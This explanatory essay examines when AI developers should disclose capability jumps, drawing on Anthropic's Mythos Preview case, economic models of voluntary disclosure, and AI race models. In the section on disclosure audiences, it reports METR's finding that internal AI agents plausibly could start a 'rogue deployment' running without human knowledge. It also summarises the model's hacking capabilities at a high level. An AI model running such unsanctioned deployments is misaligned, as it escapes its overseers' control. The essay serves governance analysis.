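# When AI Developers Should Publicly Disclose a Major Capability Jump

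## What a capability jump is and what revealing it can mean

The timing of disclosure is a problem in AI governance because the developer learns of an advanced AI model's capabilities well before the outside world does. As Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, companies run their newest models in-house for "weeks or months" before a possible public release. An internal model is one that its developer runs or tests but has not released. If tests show an internal model doing something that no public model can do, the developer has to choose whether to disclose it and, if so, to whom, in how much detail and when. If the developer stays silent, an employee or a reporter may reveal the capability anyway.

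Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this decision in early 2026. Its internal model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic announced the model, published test results, gave a small group of partners access for defensive work and withheld the model from everyone else. Sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) say that both Anthropic and OpenAI now hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. If the sources are right, the stakes have grown since Anthropic's decision.

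### Defining a capability jump

A capability jump is an improvement large enough to change what outsiders should expect or prepare for. By this definition, the size of the technical gain matters less than what outsiders already knew and could have predicted.

If scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, have risen steadily for two years, anyone can predict the next score by extending the trend, and reaching it is not a jump. It is harder to tell when a model has departed from the trend. Anthropic tried to measure this for Mythos Preview. Its staff combined hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models into a single scale of capability, fitted one straight line to the company's earlier leading models and another to the recent ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 1 would mean that progress had continued at the same rate. The ratio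 was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the break. Progress had clearly sped up, but by an uncertain amount, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level. Such a ratio also gives outsiders little to act on.

A new dangerous skill fits the definition much better. Claude Opus 4.6, until then the company's best model, had turned known bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, though in a test that left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. It also became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which the outside testers who ran it estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. However, it failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a fully patched, properly configured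 sandbox. Outsiders need to know these limits too, because a small firm with outdated software and nobody watching its network has reason to hurry, while a well-defended one has somewhat more time.

The hardest case is a model that speeds up AI research itself. Technical staff at Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI help. The company estimated that the pace of overall progress had less than doubled, because research also needs computing power to try ideas at scale. Its formal threshold for concern was roughly a doubling, so it concluded that the model fell short, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Under the definition above, the company's threshold does not settle whether outsiders should have treated this as a jump. A model that brings its successors forward by several months changes what outsiders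 should expect, even if none of them ever uses it.

The developer may not know, however, whether it has such a model. In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but most of these looked smaller or different on inspection. An announcement in those weeks would have overstated what the model had done. But a developer that waits for certainty may disclose too late. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was writing that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Such acceleration probably builds up over several models, and no single test result shows when it began.

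### What a developer can reveal

Announcements tend to conflate five things: the existence of a capability, the test results, evidence that others can check, access to the model, and the method behind it. Disclosure means telling outsiders that the capability exists, with or without providing evidence or access to the model. Release means giving some or all outsiders access. Publication of methods goes further and explains how the developer built the model, so that a competent rival could attempt the same.

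A developer can do any of these without the next. The Mythos Preview document was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not making generally available. Access can also be partial. Two months later, the company released a successor in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and training methods of both versions as undisclosed.

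A developer can publish test results that outsiders have no way to check. Without access to an internal model, outsiders have little beyond the developer's word, and the developer could understate the risks. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that their proposal for regular reports has this weakness, although they think a written record gives companies little incentive to mislead. One remedy is to let an independent body inspect the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. The public then learned from METR's *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly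 had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Readers could not repeat the inspection, but they no longer depended on the companies' own account.

Sometimes the evidence for a developer's claim includes details of its methods, so the developer must either reveal those methods or withhold the evidence. Anthropic attributed the faster progress behind Mythos Preview to human research, but it considered the details of that research, which were the most direct support for the claim, too sensitive to publish. It shared more detail with outside reviewers than with the public.

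### Who hears it

Governments can use a warning in ways that private parties cannot. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, gives the examples of cybersecurity and police responses, schools, and retraining programmes. Belfield also recalls that states used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Outside evaluators need access and time, and they can plan their work better if they know when training will end. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, so they would learn of a jump at about the same time as the staff.

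Defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, gain little from a general statement that a model is good at hacking. They need the list of flaws, or the model that finds them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Publishing the details then would have helped attackers at least as much as maintainers. Investors instead want to know whether the jump changes what the developer will earn and how far ahead of its competitors it is.

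Rivals look for the same signs of a lead. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. Belfield raises a similar concern about revealing training dates, which a competitor could try to beat.

The public has perhaps the broadest claim to disclosure. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that people deserve to know about the risks a company imposes on them, and that some knowledge is protective in itself. For example, whoever has a model that can produce photorealistic images of any scene can deceive people who don't know this is possible, but people who do know can distrust such images.

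Public disclosure of a capability jump also informs a developer's rivals. A developer can avoid this by briefing an agency, an evaluator or a group of maintainers in confidence, though someone may leak the information. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a high-level public summary and a detailed confidential report for regulators and trusted evaluators. They would also let developers briefly delay publishing some facts, such as which family a model belongs to.

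### From forecast to general release

The earliest that developers could disclose a capability jump is before training starts. Belfield suggests that they state in advance when a training run will begin and end, how much computing power it will use, what capability they expect and whether it will approach a risk threshold. Capability tends to grow with computing power and data in fairly regular ways, so a government could check these figures against one another. A forecast gives the longest but least reliable warning, as Belfield accepts, because training produces surprises. For example, Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview on security tasks. Its hacking skills grew out of its general ability in coding and reasoning, and a forecast of its overall capability could easily have missed them.

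The first results during training come next. Because early signs suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first of this kind, before opening an early version to widespread internal use on February 24, 2026.

Several proposals focus on the start of internal use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) propose that developers prepare a system card by then and share it with the staff who use the model and with selected government bodies. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first, with a comprehensive report for a major capability jump. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice already require some reporting on internal use.

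The limited release of Mythos Preview followed on April 7, 42 days after the first internal use. A purely quarterly report could have missed that whole interval, so for a jump, Charnock's rule depends on the developer recognising a significant change and reporting it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable 5 became available to everyone on June 9. That was 63 days after the April announcement and 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. Because Fable 5 was a new model, the 105 days measure how long the public waited for this class of capability rather than the delay of any one model. Part of the wait went into safeguards, which Anthropic said it had spent the past few months improving until they were robust enough for general use.

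Comparable figures are scarce. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023. It also quotes system cards that mention internal use before release for three 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the quoted passages contain no start dates, so outsiders can't calculate the interval from them. The interval's length also depends on the starting point chosen. Anthropic's staff began with an early version of Mythos Preview, so counting from the end of training would give fewer than 42 days.

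As progress accelerates, a lag of the same number of days means a larger difference in capability, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). A lag of six months in one case and six weeks in another therefore doesn't show that the public is catching up. Patel expects the number of days to grow too, since safeguards, interfaces and legal work all take time that a company could spend on the next model. Some researchers share this expectation. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Others pointed to factors that work against secrecy, including commercial pressure, staff who leak milestones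 and a culture of boasting.

### Racing, oversight and preparedness

The choice among these dates matters mainly because it affects racing between developers, oversight and public preparedness. Racing means that developers hurry to get or stay ahead and do less safety work as a result. Oversight is the ability of governments and outside evaluators to examine what a developer is doing and to step in. Preparedness depends on how much time and information everyone else has to adapt.

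If oversight were the only concern, the best time to disclose would be the start of internal use or earlier. METR argues that before any customer has access to a model, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue goals nobody intended. Anthropic does not dispute the general point, and a spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But oversight requires only a few well-informed people, who can keep what they learn confidential.

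Preparing for a new capability requires telling many more people about it, and the right time to tell them depends on the capability. If a model can forge convincing images, the main defence is for the public to know that, so there is little reason to wait. The people who maintain software should hear first about a model that can find flaws in it. METR compares this to security researchers' custom of not announcing a flaw on the day they find it, and it grants that secrecy about a model provides some security.

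The effect on racing is the least settled of the three. Charnock and colleagues would move sensitive figures into confidential reports for fear of provoking competitors. Patel argues nearly the reverse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits on self-improving AI among its principles for legislation, and one of its ideas is a waiting period before a new model may help develop a stronger one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of that wait, and he expects this to reduce racing. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Patel has in mind a law that binds every company to the same wait, whereas Charnock and colleagues are considering a company whose competitors remain free to respond as they like.

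Oversight was a reason to tell a regulator about Mythos Preview by February 24, and maintainers could have used a report of each flaw as soon as Anthropic had confirmed it. The fourfold gain in staff productivity is harder to decide about, because knowing of it was as useful to a competitor deciding whether to speed up as to anyone trying to judge how soon stronger models would arrive.

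## Economic models of when firms volunteer news

Economists have studied a simpler version of the developer's decision since about 1980. In their models, a firm knows something about its own value that outsiders do not, and it can tell them or keep quiet. It wants outsiders to value it as highly as possible, and they know this. In the earliest models, such a firm discloses everything, good or bad. Real firms don't, and most later models were built to explain why. Not all of those explanations apply to a capability jump, because a jump that pleases investors may also spur rivals and alarm regulators.

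### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller can't lie, but may say nothing or something vague, such as "at least three". If the seller says nothing, buyers can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have said so to get a better price. If the seller says "at least six", they can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers offer the lowest price consistent with what they have heard, so the seller does best to state the exact number.

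The same reasoning applies to a firm whose value lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If no firm disclosed, outsiders would value each at the average, 0.5, and every firm worth more than that would gain by disclosing. Once those firms have disclosed, the silent ones are worth 0.25 on average, so every firm above 0.25 has a reason to disclose. The average among the rest falls to 0.125, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. To see why it can't stop partway, suppose firms disclose above some threshold T and stay silent below it. Outsiders then value a silent firm at T/2. But a firm worth slightly less than T would get nearly T by disclosing, so it would not stay silent. Only T = 0 is stable, where every firm except the worst discloses.

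Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Because the salesman could always reveal everything, he only chooses a report that leads the buyer to expect at least as much quality as the full data would. A rational buyer's expectations are right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. Since they are never too low, they must always match what the full data would imply.

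Unravelling requires that the firm have news and that outsiders know it does. Outsiders must agree on which news is good, draw the right conclusion from silence, and be able to check what the firm tells them. Milgrom concedes that the buyer in his analysis can, in effect, verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Disclosure must also cost the firm nothing, and the firm must care only about how highly outsiders value it. An AI developer with an unreleased model meets few of these conditions. Outsiders may not know what the model can do or even that it exists, they usually can't test it, and rivals can use what the developer discloses.

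Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, say five results out of fifty. The salesman then reports the five best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of the five. Developers choose which benchmark results to announce, and readers could sensibly make the same assumption about the ones left out.

### A fixed cost of disclosure

Once rivals know what a firm knows, they can copy it or try to counter it. Economists call the firm's loss a proprietary cost. In a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, the firm pays a fixed cost c whenever it discloses. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through the algebra. A firm worth x ends up with x − c if it discloses and with the average value of the silent firms if it doesn't. At the threshold T the two are equal:

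T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The right-hand side is the average value of all firms worth T or less. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that average is T/2, so

T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

At a cost of 0.2, every firm worth less than 0.4 thus stays silent. Outsiders value a silent firm at 0.2, so a firm worth 0.4 nets 0.2 whether or not it discloses. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no firm discloses, because even the most valuable firm would net no more than the average firm value, which it could get by staying silent.

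Zhu suggests in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, that the proprietary cost may fall over time and that this could explain why firms report some news late. In the example above, a firm worth 0.3 stays silent while the cost is 0.2. If the cost drops to 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.2 and the firm discloses. An AI developer's cost probably falls as rivals approach the same capability and have less to learn from the disclosure. The developer would then disclose when the public has little time left before a rival releases something similar.

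According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia later showed that more precise information lowers the disclosure threshold, because withholding it hurts the firm more. This suggests that a developer is more likely to volunteer a clear result, such as a count of working attacks on a browser, than an uncertain one, such as an estimate of how much a model speeds up its own research.

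Smith points out that, on average, the firm gains nothing from disclosure. Outsiders' valuations average 0.5 whatever firms do, and when disclosure costs 0.2, the firm discloses in 60 percent of cases and so pays 0.12 on average. It would be better off if it could commit in advance to never disclosing. A developer might get the same benefit from a policy of never commenting on unreleased models, but only if investors believed it would stick to the policy when it had good news.

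### Doubt about whether there is news

Firms also hold back news that rivals could not use. Dye (1985) offers an explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, with earnings forecasts as the main example. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has any news, and a manager without news can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. Jung and Kwon (1988) develop this explanation further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

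Let q be the chance that the firm has news. The silent firms are a mixture of those without news, which make up a share 1 − q of all firms and are worth 0.5 on average, and those hiding a value below T, which make up a share qT and are worth T/2 on average. Outsiders therefore value a silent firm at

P = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT].

A firm at the threshold is indifferent, so T = P. Multiplying out gives

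qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0.

If q is 0.5, this becomes T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Half the firms have no news and another 21 percent are hiding news, so an outsider who hears nothing from a firm should put the chance that it is hiding news at about 29 percent.

The threshold falls as outsiders become surer that there is news, to 0.24 when q is 0.9 and 0.09 when q is 0.99. People who follow AI assume that the leading developers have better models in-house, but far fewer would have guessed that one of those models could break into major operating systems. A rule could require developers to announce when they had finished testing a new model for a named danger, without requiring them to publish the results. Outsiders would then know that results existed, and in this economic model that knowledge alone would lead developers to disclose more of them.

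General optimism about AI would not have the same effect. Smith shows that if values follow a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on their average or spread. When outsiders expect more, the threshold for disclosure rises with their expectations, and firms disclose as often as before.

### Waiting for outside news

When outsiders can also learn relevant news from another source, a firm has to decide when to disclose as well as whether to. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study a firm that knows such public news is coming. The firm can't take back a disclosure, but if it waits, it can decide after seeing the public news. If that news is good, outsiders may value the silent firm at more than its own news would justify, and if it is bad, the firm can still disclose. Firms therefore delay, and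 according to Acharya's summary of the paper, they may stop disclosing just before the public news.

Suppose that outsiders value silent firms at 0.41 and a firm is hiding news that it is worth 0.4. If bad news about the industry then lowers the valuation of silent firms to 0.3 but doesn't change this firm's own value, the firm gains 0.1 by disclosing, and other firms in its position do the same. Bad outside news therefore sets off a cluster of announcements, while good news slows them. Jung and Kwon add that when managers respond to bad news with information showing that things are less bad than people feared, investors can infer that the managers had probably been withholding it.

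For an AI developer, the outside news is often a rival's announcement, which investors can take in two ways. If they think the rival will now win this developer's customers, the news is bad for the developer, which then has a reason to reveal its own capability jump within days. If they conclude that the whole industry is advancing faster, the news is good and the developer can wait, though it may still choose to disclose. In *American Disclosure Options*, by Back, Carlin and colleagues, firms whose values move together hold back in the hope that another will announce something especially good and lift them all. When the other firm's news is only moderately good, they disclose too. Disclosures will therefore probably cluster unless the rival's news is spectacular and investors think everyone will share in it. When disclosures cluster, the people who have to respond, such as software maintainers,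 would receive several warnings at once, some of which they could have had earlier.

Investors can draw inferences from the date of a disclosure. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn two facts over two periods. If two managers have each disclosed the same single fact by the end, one early and one late, investors in equilibrium value the late discloser's firm more highly, even though the early discloser might seem less likely to be hiding something.

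The explanation in Guttman and colleagues' 2011 draft starts from investors' suspicion that each manager also knows the other fact and is hiding it. If a manager who disclosed late had known the other fact from the start and it had been middling, the manager would have gained by disclosing it in the first period. Because the manager disclosed nothing then, investors can rule out a hidden middling fact known since the first period. Such facts are worse than investors expect on average, so ruling them out raises the estimate.

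This result is unlikely to hold for a capability jump, because it assumes that when a manager learns a fact is unrelated to the firm's value. The date a developer first had a capability shows how fast the developer is progressing, which is much of what investors and rivals want to know. Regulators would also have little reason to think better of a developer for warning them late.

### News that may leak

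In the models above, the firm can keep news secret for as long as it likes. *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure* (Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, 2022) adds a chance that withheld news leaks. Investors may then learn the firm's exact value (a perfect leak, in the paper's terms) or only that the manager withheld news (an uninformative leak).

Vague leaks encourage disclosure more than perfect ones do. A firm at the threshold between disclosing and hiding loses nothing from a perfect leak, since investors then value it as if it had disclosed. After a vague leak, investors group it with every firm that is hiding something worse, so it discloses first to avoid this. However, leaks also discourage disclosure. The more often secrets get out, the more likely it is that a firm with no leak has no secret. Investors therefore value silent firms more highly, which increases the benefit of hiding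 news successfully.

The earlier example shows both effects. Suppose again that a firm has news half the time, and that half of all withheld news now leaks. When investors have heard nothing, from the firm or from a leak, they value it at

P = (0.5 + 0.25T²) / (1 + 0.5T).

If every leak is perfect, the threshold satisfies T = P and rises from 0.41 to 0.45, so firms disclose less than with no leaks. If every leak is vague, a firm that stays silent is equally likely to get P or T/2, the average value of the firms that hide. The condition becomes T = P/2 + T/4, and the threshold falls to 0.30. Ebert and colleagues also consider a mixed case in which the firm has news 80 percent of the time and nine leaks in ten are perfect. The threshold then rises as the share of withheld news that leaks grows to 72 percent, and falls beyond that.

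They give the iPhone 12 as an example of a vague leak. In early 2020, leaks indicated production delays, investors speculated about a delay of several months, and Apple's share price fell. In July, the company's finance chief corrected these expectations, which were too pessimistic, by announcing that the delay would be a few weeks.

Anonymous remarks by employees that their company has something far more powerful than its public models, like those in Mills's reporting, are close to the vague kind, while a leaked draft announcement with test results is close to the perfect kind. A developer should therefore worry more about rumours than about stolen documents, at least as far as investors are concerned, and be readier to disclose early if its staff talk loosely.

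How much a firm worries about a leak should also depend on its time horizon. A manager who cares about the long-run share price can wait for the leak, but must then answer it in full, because investors know there is news and unravelling applies. A manager who cares about this month's price needs to avoid the dip between the leak and the answer. On this account, a developer about to sell shares is more likely to pre-empt a leak than one with years of funding in hand.

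Ebert and colleagues treat leaks as accidents that are equally likely whatever the firm is hiding. That assumption fits leaks from a lost phone better than leaks by employees. Employees of an AI company may be more willing to talk if they think the secret is dangerous, which would make the most alarming capabilities the hardest to keep secret.

### Investors, rivals and regulators

In 1983, Bhattacharya and Ritter analysed a firm that needs outside money for its research. To get good terms, it must show financiers that the research is promising, but whatever it shows them also helps its competitors. The firm discloses part of what it knows and gives away some of its lead.

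Darrough and Stoughton (1990) considered an established firm that wants a high share price but also wants to keep a competitor out of its market. As Smith explains, good news about the market attracts the competitor. If the competitor is already optimistic or can enter cheaply, it will probably enter whatever the firm does, so the firm may as well disclose the news to please its investors, and unravelling occurs. If the competitor is pessimistic or entry is expensive, its decision may depend on the disclosure, so the firm may keep quiet. For AI, this suggests that a developer will disclose progress its rivals already expect and withhold news that would change their plans. A capability jump is by definition news that would change rivals' plans, and it is also the news the public most needs to hear.

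Whether a firm volunteers good news depends largely on whether the news is also good for its competitors. Smith gives major technological progress as an example of news that may lead competitors to produce less. The firm then has reason to disclose it to both investors and competitors. News of strong demand for a product that they all sell encourages competitors to produce more. News of a capability jump can have both effects, because it shows that the developer is ahead and that the capability is possible and worth pursuing. Whether competitors slow down or speed up is a question for models of races.

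Even the type of competition can reverse the result. In a 1993 paper by Darrough, which Smith summarises, two firms decide in advance whether to share what they learn about demand or about their own costs. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, each prefers to reveal its costs and conceal what it knows about demand. If they compete on price, each prefers to reveal demand and conceal costs. For example, a developer that announces it has found a much cheaper way to run its models would discourage a rival that must decide how much capacity to build, but could start a price war with a rival that can change its prices overnight. Because the predictions depend so heavily on such details, they give little guidance on any particular announcement.

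Rivals and regulators are likely to react more strongly to a bigger capability jump, which a fixed proprietary cost also fails to capture. In the models of Verrecchia and Dye, firms always disclose the best news and withhold only mediocre news. Smith notes that Wagenhofer (1990) considered an outside party that is more likely to harm the firm after better news, and found equilibria in which the firm discloses only moderate values.

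To see how this can happen, suppose that values again run evenly from 0 to 1, that outsiders know the firm has news, and that disclosure is free unless the value is above 0.8. Above that level, disclosure brings a reaction that costs the firm 0.6, whereas silence brings none. Firms above 0.8 now stay silent, along with those below some threshold T. The average value of the silent firms is

(T²/2 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (T + 0.2).

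Setting this equal to T gives T² + 0.4T − 0.36 = 0, so T is about 0.43. A firm worth 1 would keep only 0.4 after disclosing, less than the 0.43 it gets by staying silent. Firms worth between 0.43 and 0.8 disclose. Poor firms can stay silent because excellent firms do too. They would have to disclose if the only other silent firms were as poor as they are. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the developer has failed or has a breakthrough it is afraid to announce.

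Investors and regulators can draw opposite conclusions from the same silence. An extremely sceptical investor assumes that a silent developer has a weak model, while an extremely sceptical regulator assumes that it has a dangerous one. A developer with a modest, safe model can reassure both by disclosing. If a developer with a powerful, dangerous model disclosed, it would please investors but prompt the restrictions it fears. Unravelling happens when the best of the remaining silent firms repeatedly choose to disclose, so it may never start if the audiences disagree about which firms are best.

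Some of the simpler predictions still hold with this mixture of audiences, but the prediction that the largest jumps are disclosed first does not. A rival's announcement should still prompt other developers to disclose, because it leaves them less to protect and changes what investors think. Vague leaks should still encourage disclosure if outsiders imagine something worse for the developer than the truth. If the truth is more alarming than the rumour, a developer worried about regulators may prefer to leave the rumour uncorrected.

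Secrecy also restricts what a firm can do, which the threshold models leave out. *Voluntary Disclosure in Leader-Follower Games* (2022) considers a leading firm that acts first while a follower watches. To hide its information, the leader has to avoid any action that would reveal it, even the best one, so it discloses more than it otherwise would. Anthropic could hardly have given partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive work while hiding that the model could find serious flaws. A developer that only wants to use its model for in-house research would give up less by keeping the model's capabilities secret.

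Adding more developers may not help either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that if disclosure is costly, then under some conditions each party reveals less when it expects others to reveal more. The audience can be worse off with more informants. If three developers find that their models have the same dangerous skill, each may leave the announcement to the others.

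### Intermediate research results

A capability jump may be a step towards something more valuable, such as when a model speeds up work on its successor. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model two firms racing to develop a product. Each can use an existing technology or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and offer its rival a licence, or keep it secret.

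Let W_L be the two firms' combined expected payoff if they share the technology and W_C their combined payoff if the discoverer hides it. Let V_P be what the rival can expect once it knows of the discovery but has no licence, and V_C what it can expect while the discovery is secret. The discoverer sets the price of the licence, so it keeps W_L − V_P if it discloses and W_C − V_C if it doesn't. It therefore discloses only if

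W_L − W_C > V_P − V_C.

The joint gain from sharing must exceed what the rival gains merely by learning of the discovery, which lets it change its plans. Suppose development takes 12 months on average with the old technology and three with the new one, and finding the new one takes six. If neither firm can patent and each can see the other's progress, Kim and Poggi's conditions imply that both look for the new technology until one finds it. The other then stops looking and switches to developing with the old one, because its best chance is to get lucky and finish before the leader. If the discovery is secret, the rival doesn't know when to switch.

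In this model, firms that can patent hide their discoveries if the prize is very large and the law strongly protects a firm that was already using an invention when someone else patented it. With a smaller prize or weaker protection, they disclose and license. The prize for leading in AI is large. A developer can also announce a capability without sharing the method, but in the model this combines the disadvantages of hiding and disclosing, because the rival could react and the firms would gain nothing from sharing. If developers still make such announcements, they must be doing so for investors, customers or the public, whom the model leaves out.

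Kim and Poggi count slower innovation as a loss to society. Someone who thinks AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety work could accept their analysis and still welcome the secrecy, at least for slowing innovation.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models firms that don't know whether the first stage of the research is possible at all. A firm that solves it early discloses at once and collects a reward before its rival can claim a share. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, because its rival is losing hope and may soon quit. A firm that goes long enough without solving it gives up.

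The speed at which hope fades depends on both firms. If α is the initial probability that the first stage is possible, and H is the rate at which each firm would then solve it, the probability after a time t without news is

αe^(−2Ht) / (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

The factor of 2 appears because, in the early period when any success would be announced immediately, a rival's silence lowers the probability as much as the firm's own failure does. With α at 0.5 and H at 0.5 a year, the probability falls to about 0.27 after one year. An announcement raises it to 1. So a developer that announces a capability may revive a line of research its rivals were about to drop, even if it reveals nothing about its methods. Keeping quiet would leave the developer as the only one with the capability, which is better for limiting the spread of the technology than for oversight.

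Firms can also hide and reveal in the opposite order. Song and Zhao contrast their result with work by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which a discovery gains value as it matures and researchers keep it secret at first, then disclose it later. A developer still learning what its model can do, as Anthropic was in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, is probably closer to that case.

### What these models leave out

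The firms in these models ignore the harm that the public could avoid by hearing about a capability. In Verrecchia's model, a firm discloses if its value x minus the disclosure cost c is at least as large as the valuation of a silent firm. With a disclosure cost of 0.2, the firm discloses when x is at least 0.4, however large the harm is.

A government that cared about everyone would use a different rule from the firm's. Changes in a firm's share price mostly move money between investors, so they matter little to society. If the proprietary cost is also a loss to society, disclosure is worthwhile whenever h is greater than 0.2, whatever the firm is worth. The firm then stays silent in 40 percent of the cases in which it should disclose, and if h is less than 0.2, it discloses in 60 percent of the cases in which it should not. The firm's cost is also a poor measure of society's. When rivals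 use the information to make better products, their customers gain, as Smith notes. If rivals respond by cutting back on safety work, society may lose far more than the firm does.

The economic models also rank news by its value to the firm, which is a poor guide to danger. An AI model that excels at both programming and hacking would be very valuable and very dangerous. But one that could help a novice make a pathogen might earn its developer nothing and bring legal trouble, so the developer would want to hide that ability even with no rivals.

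The value of h depends on who hears the news and when, as with the unfixed flaws that Mythos Preview found. The standard models allow only a single announcement that everyone hears. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of the proprietary cost, so a developer that feared only its rivals would have much less reason to hold back. A developer that feared the regulator would be no more willing to disclose than before.

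Firms sometimes volunteer news that hurts them. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that managers forecast bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. In those models, managers care only about the short-term share price, whereas real managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent. Anthropic's motives for publishing tests of what Mythos Preview could do to other people's software are similarly hard to determine. The company may have acted out of concern for the public, but the publication was also good news for investors and a defence against later blame.

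## Race models: when revealing progress slows rivals and when it spurs them

A developer that announces a capability jump may hope its rivals will give up. Song and Zhao list this among the motives economists have proposed for revealing intermediate results: a firm can show its strength, signal that it is committed to the race, or drive out a competitor that dislikes risk. But rivals may conclude they are close behind and start racing, and an accident could then harm everyone.

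Researchers have built formal models of such races since at least 2013. The earliest of the four below led its creators to call information about rivals a hazard in itself. Later models qualify that claim according to how much luck the race involves, how quickly rivals can see what a developer is doing, and whether they can respond.

### A close second place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then sets its safety level once, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

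A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − η if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where η is the enmity between teams. At η = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The danger of public information comes from a close second place. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by a gap Δ. If the leader keeps safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The leader is therefore secure only if

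s − Δ ≤ (1 − η)s, which means s ≤ Δ/η.

With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, a leader that kept its safety at 0.5 would tempt the runner-up to cut its own to just under 0.3 and win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the gap were 1 or more, it could win without taking any risk.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that falling behind in a simulated race makes people less careful. But a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities vary widely, this happens less often than the second-place team being close behind the leader.

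Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know even their own capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster in three example settings:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, η = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, η = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, η = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

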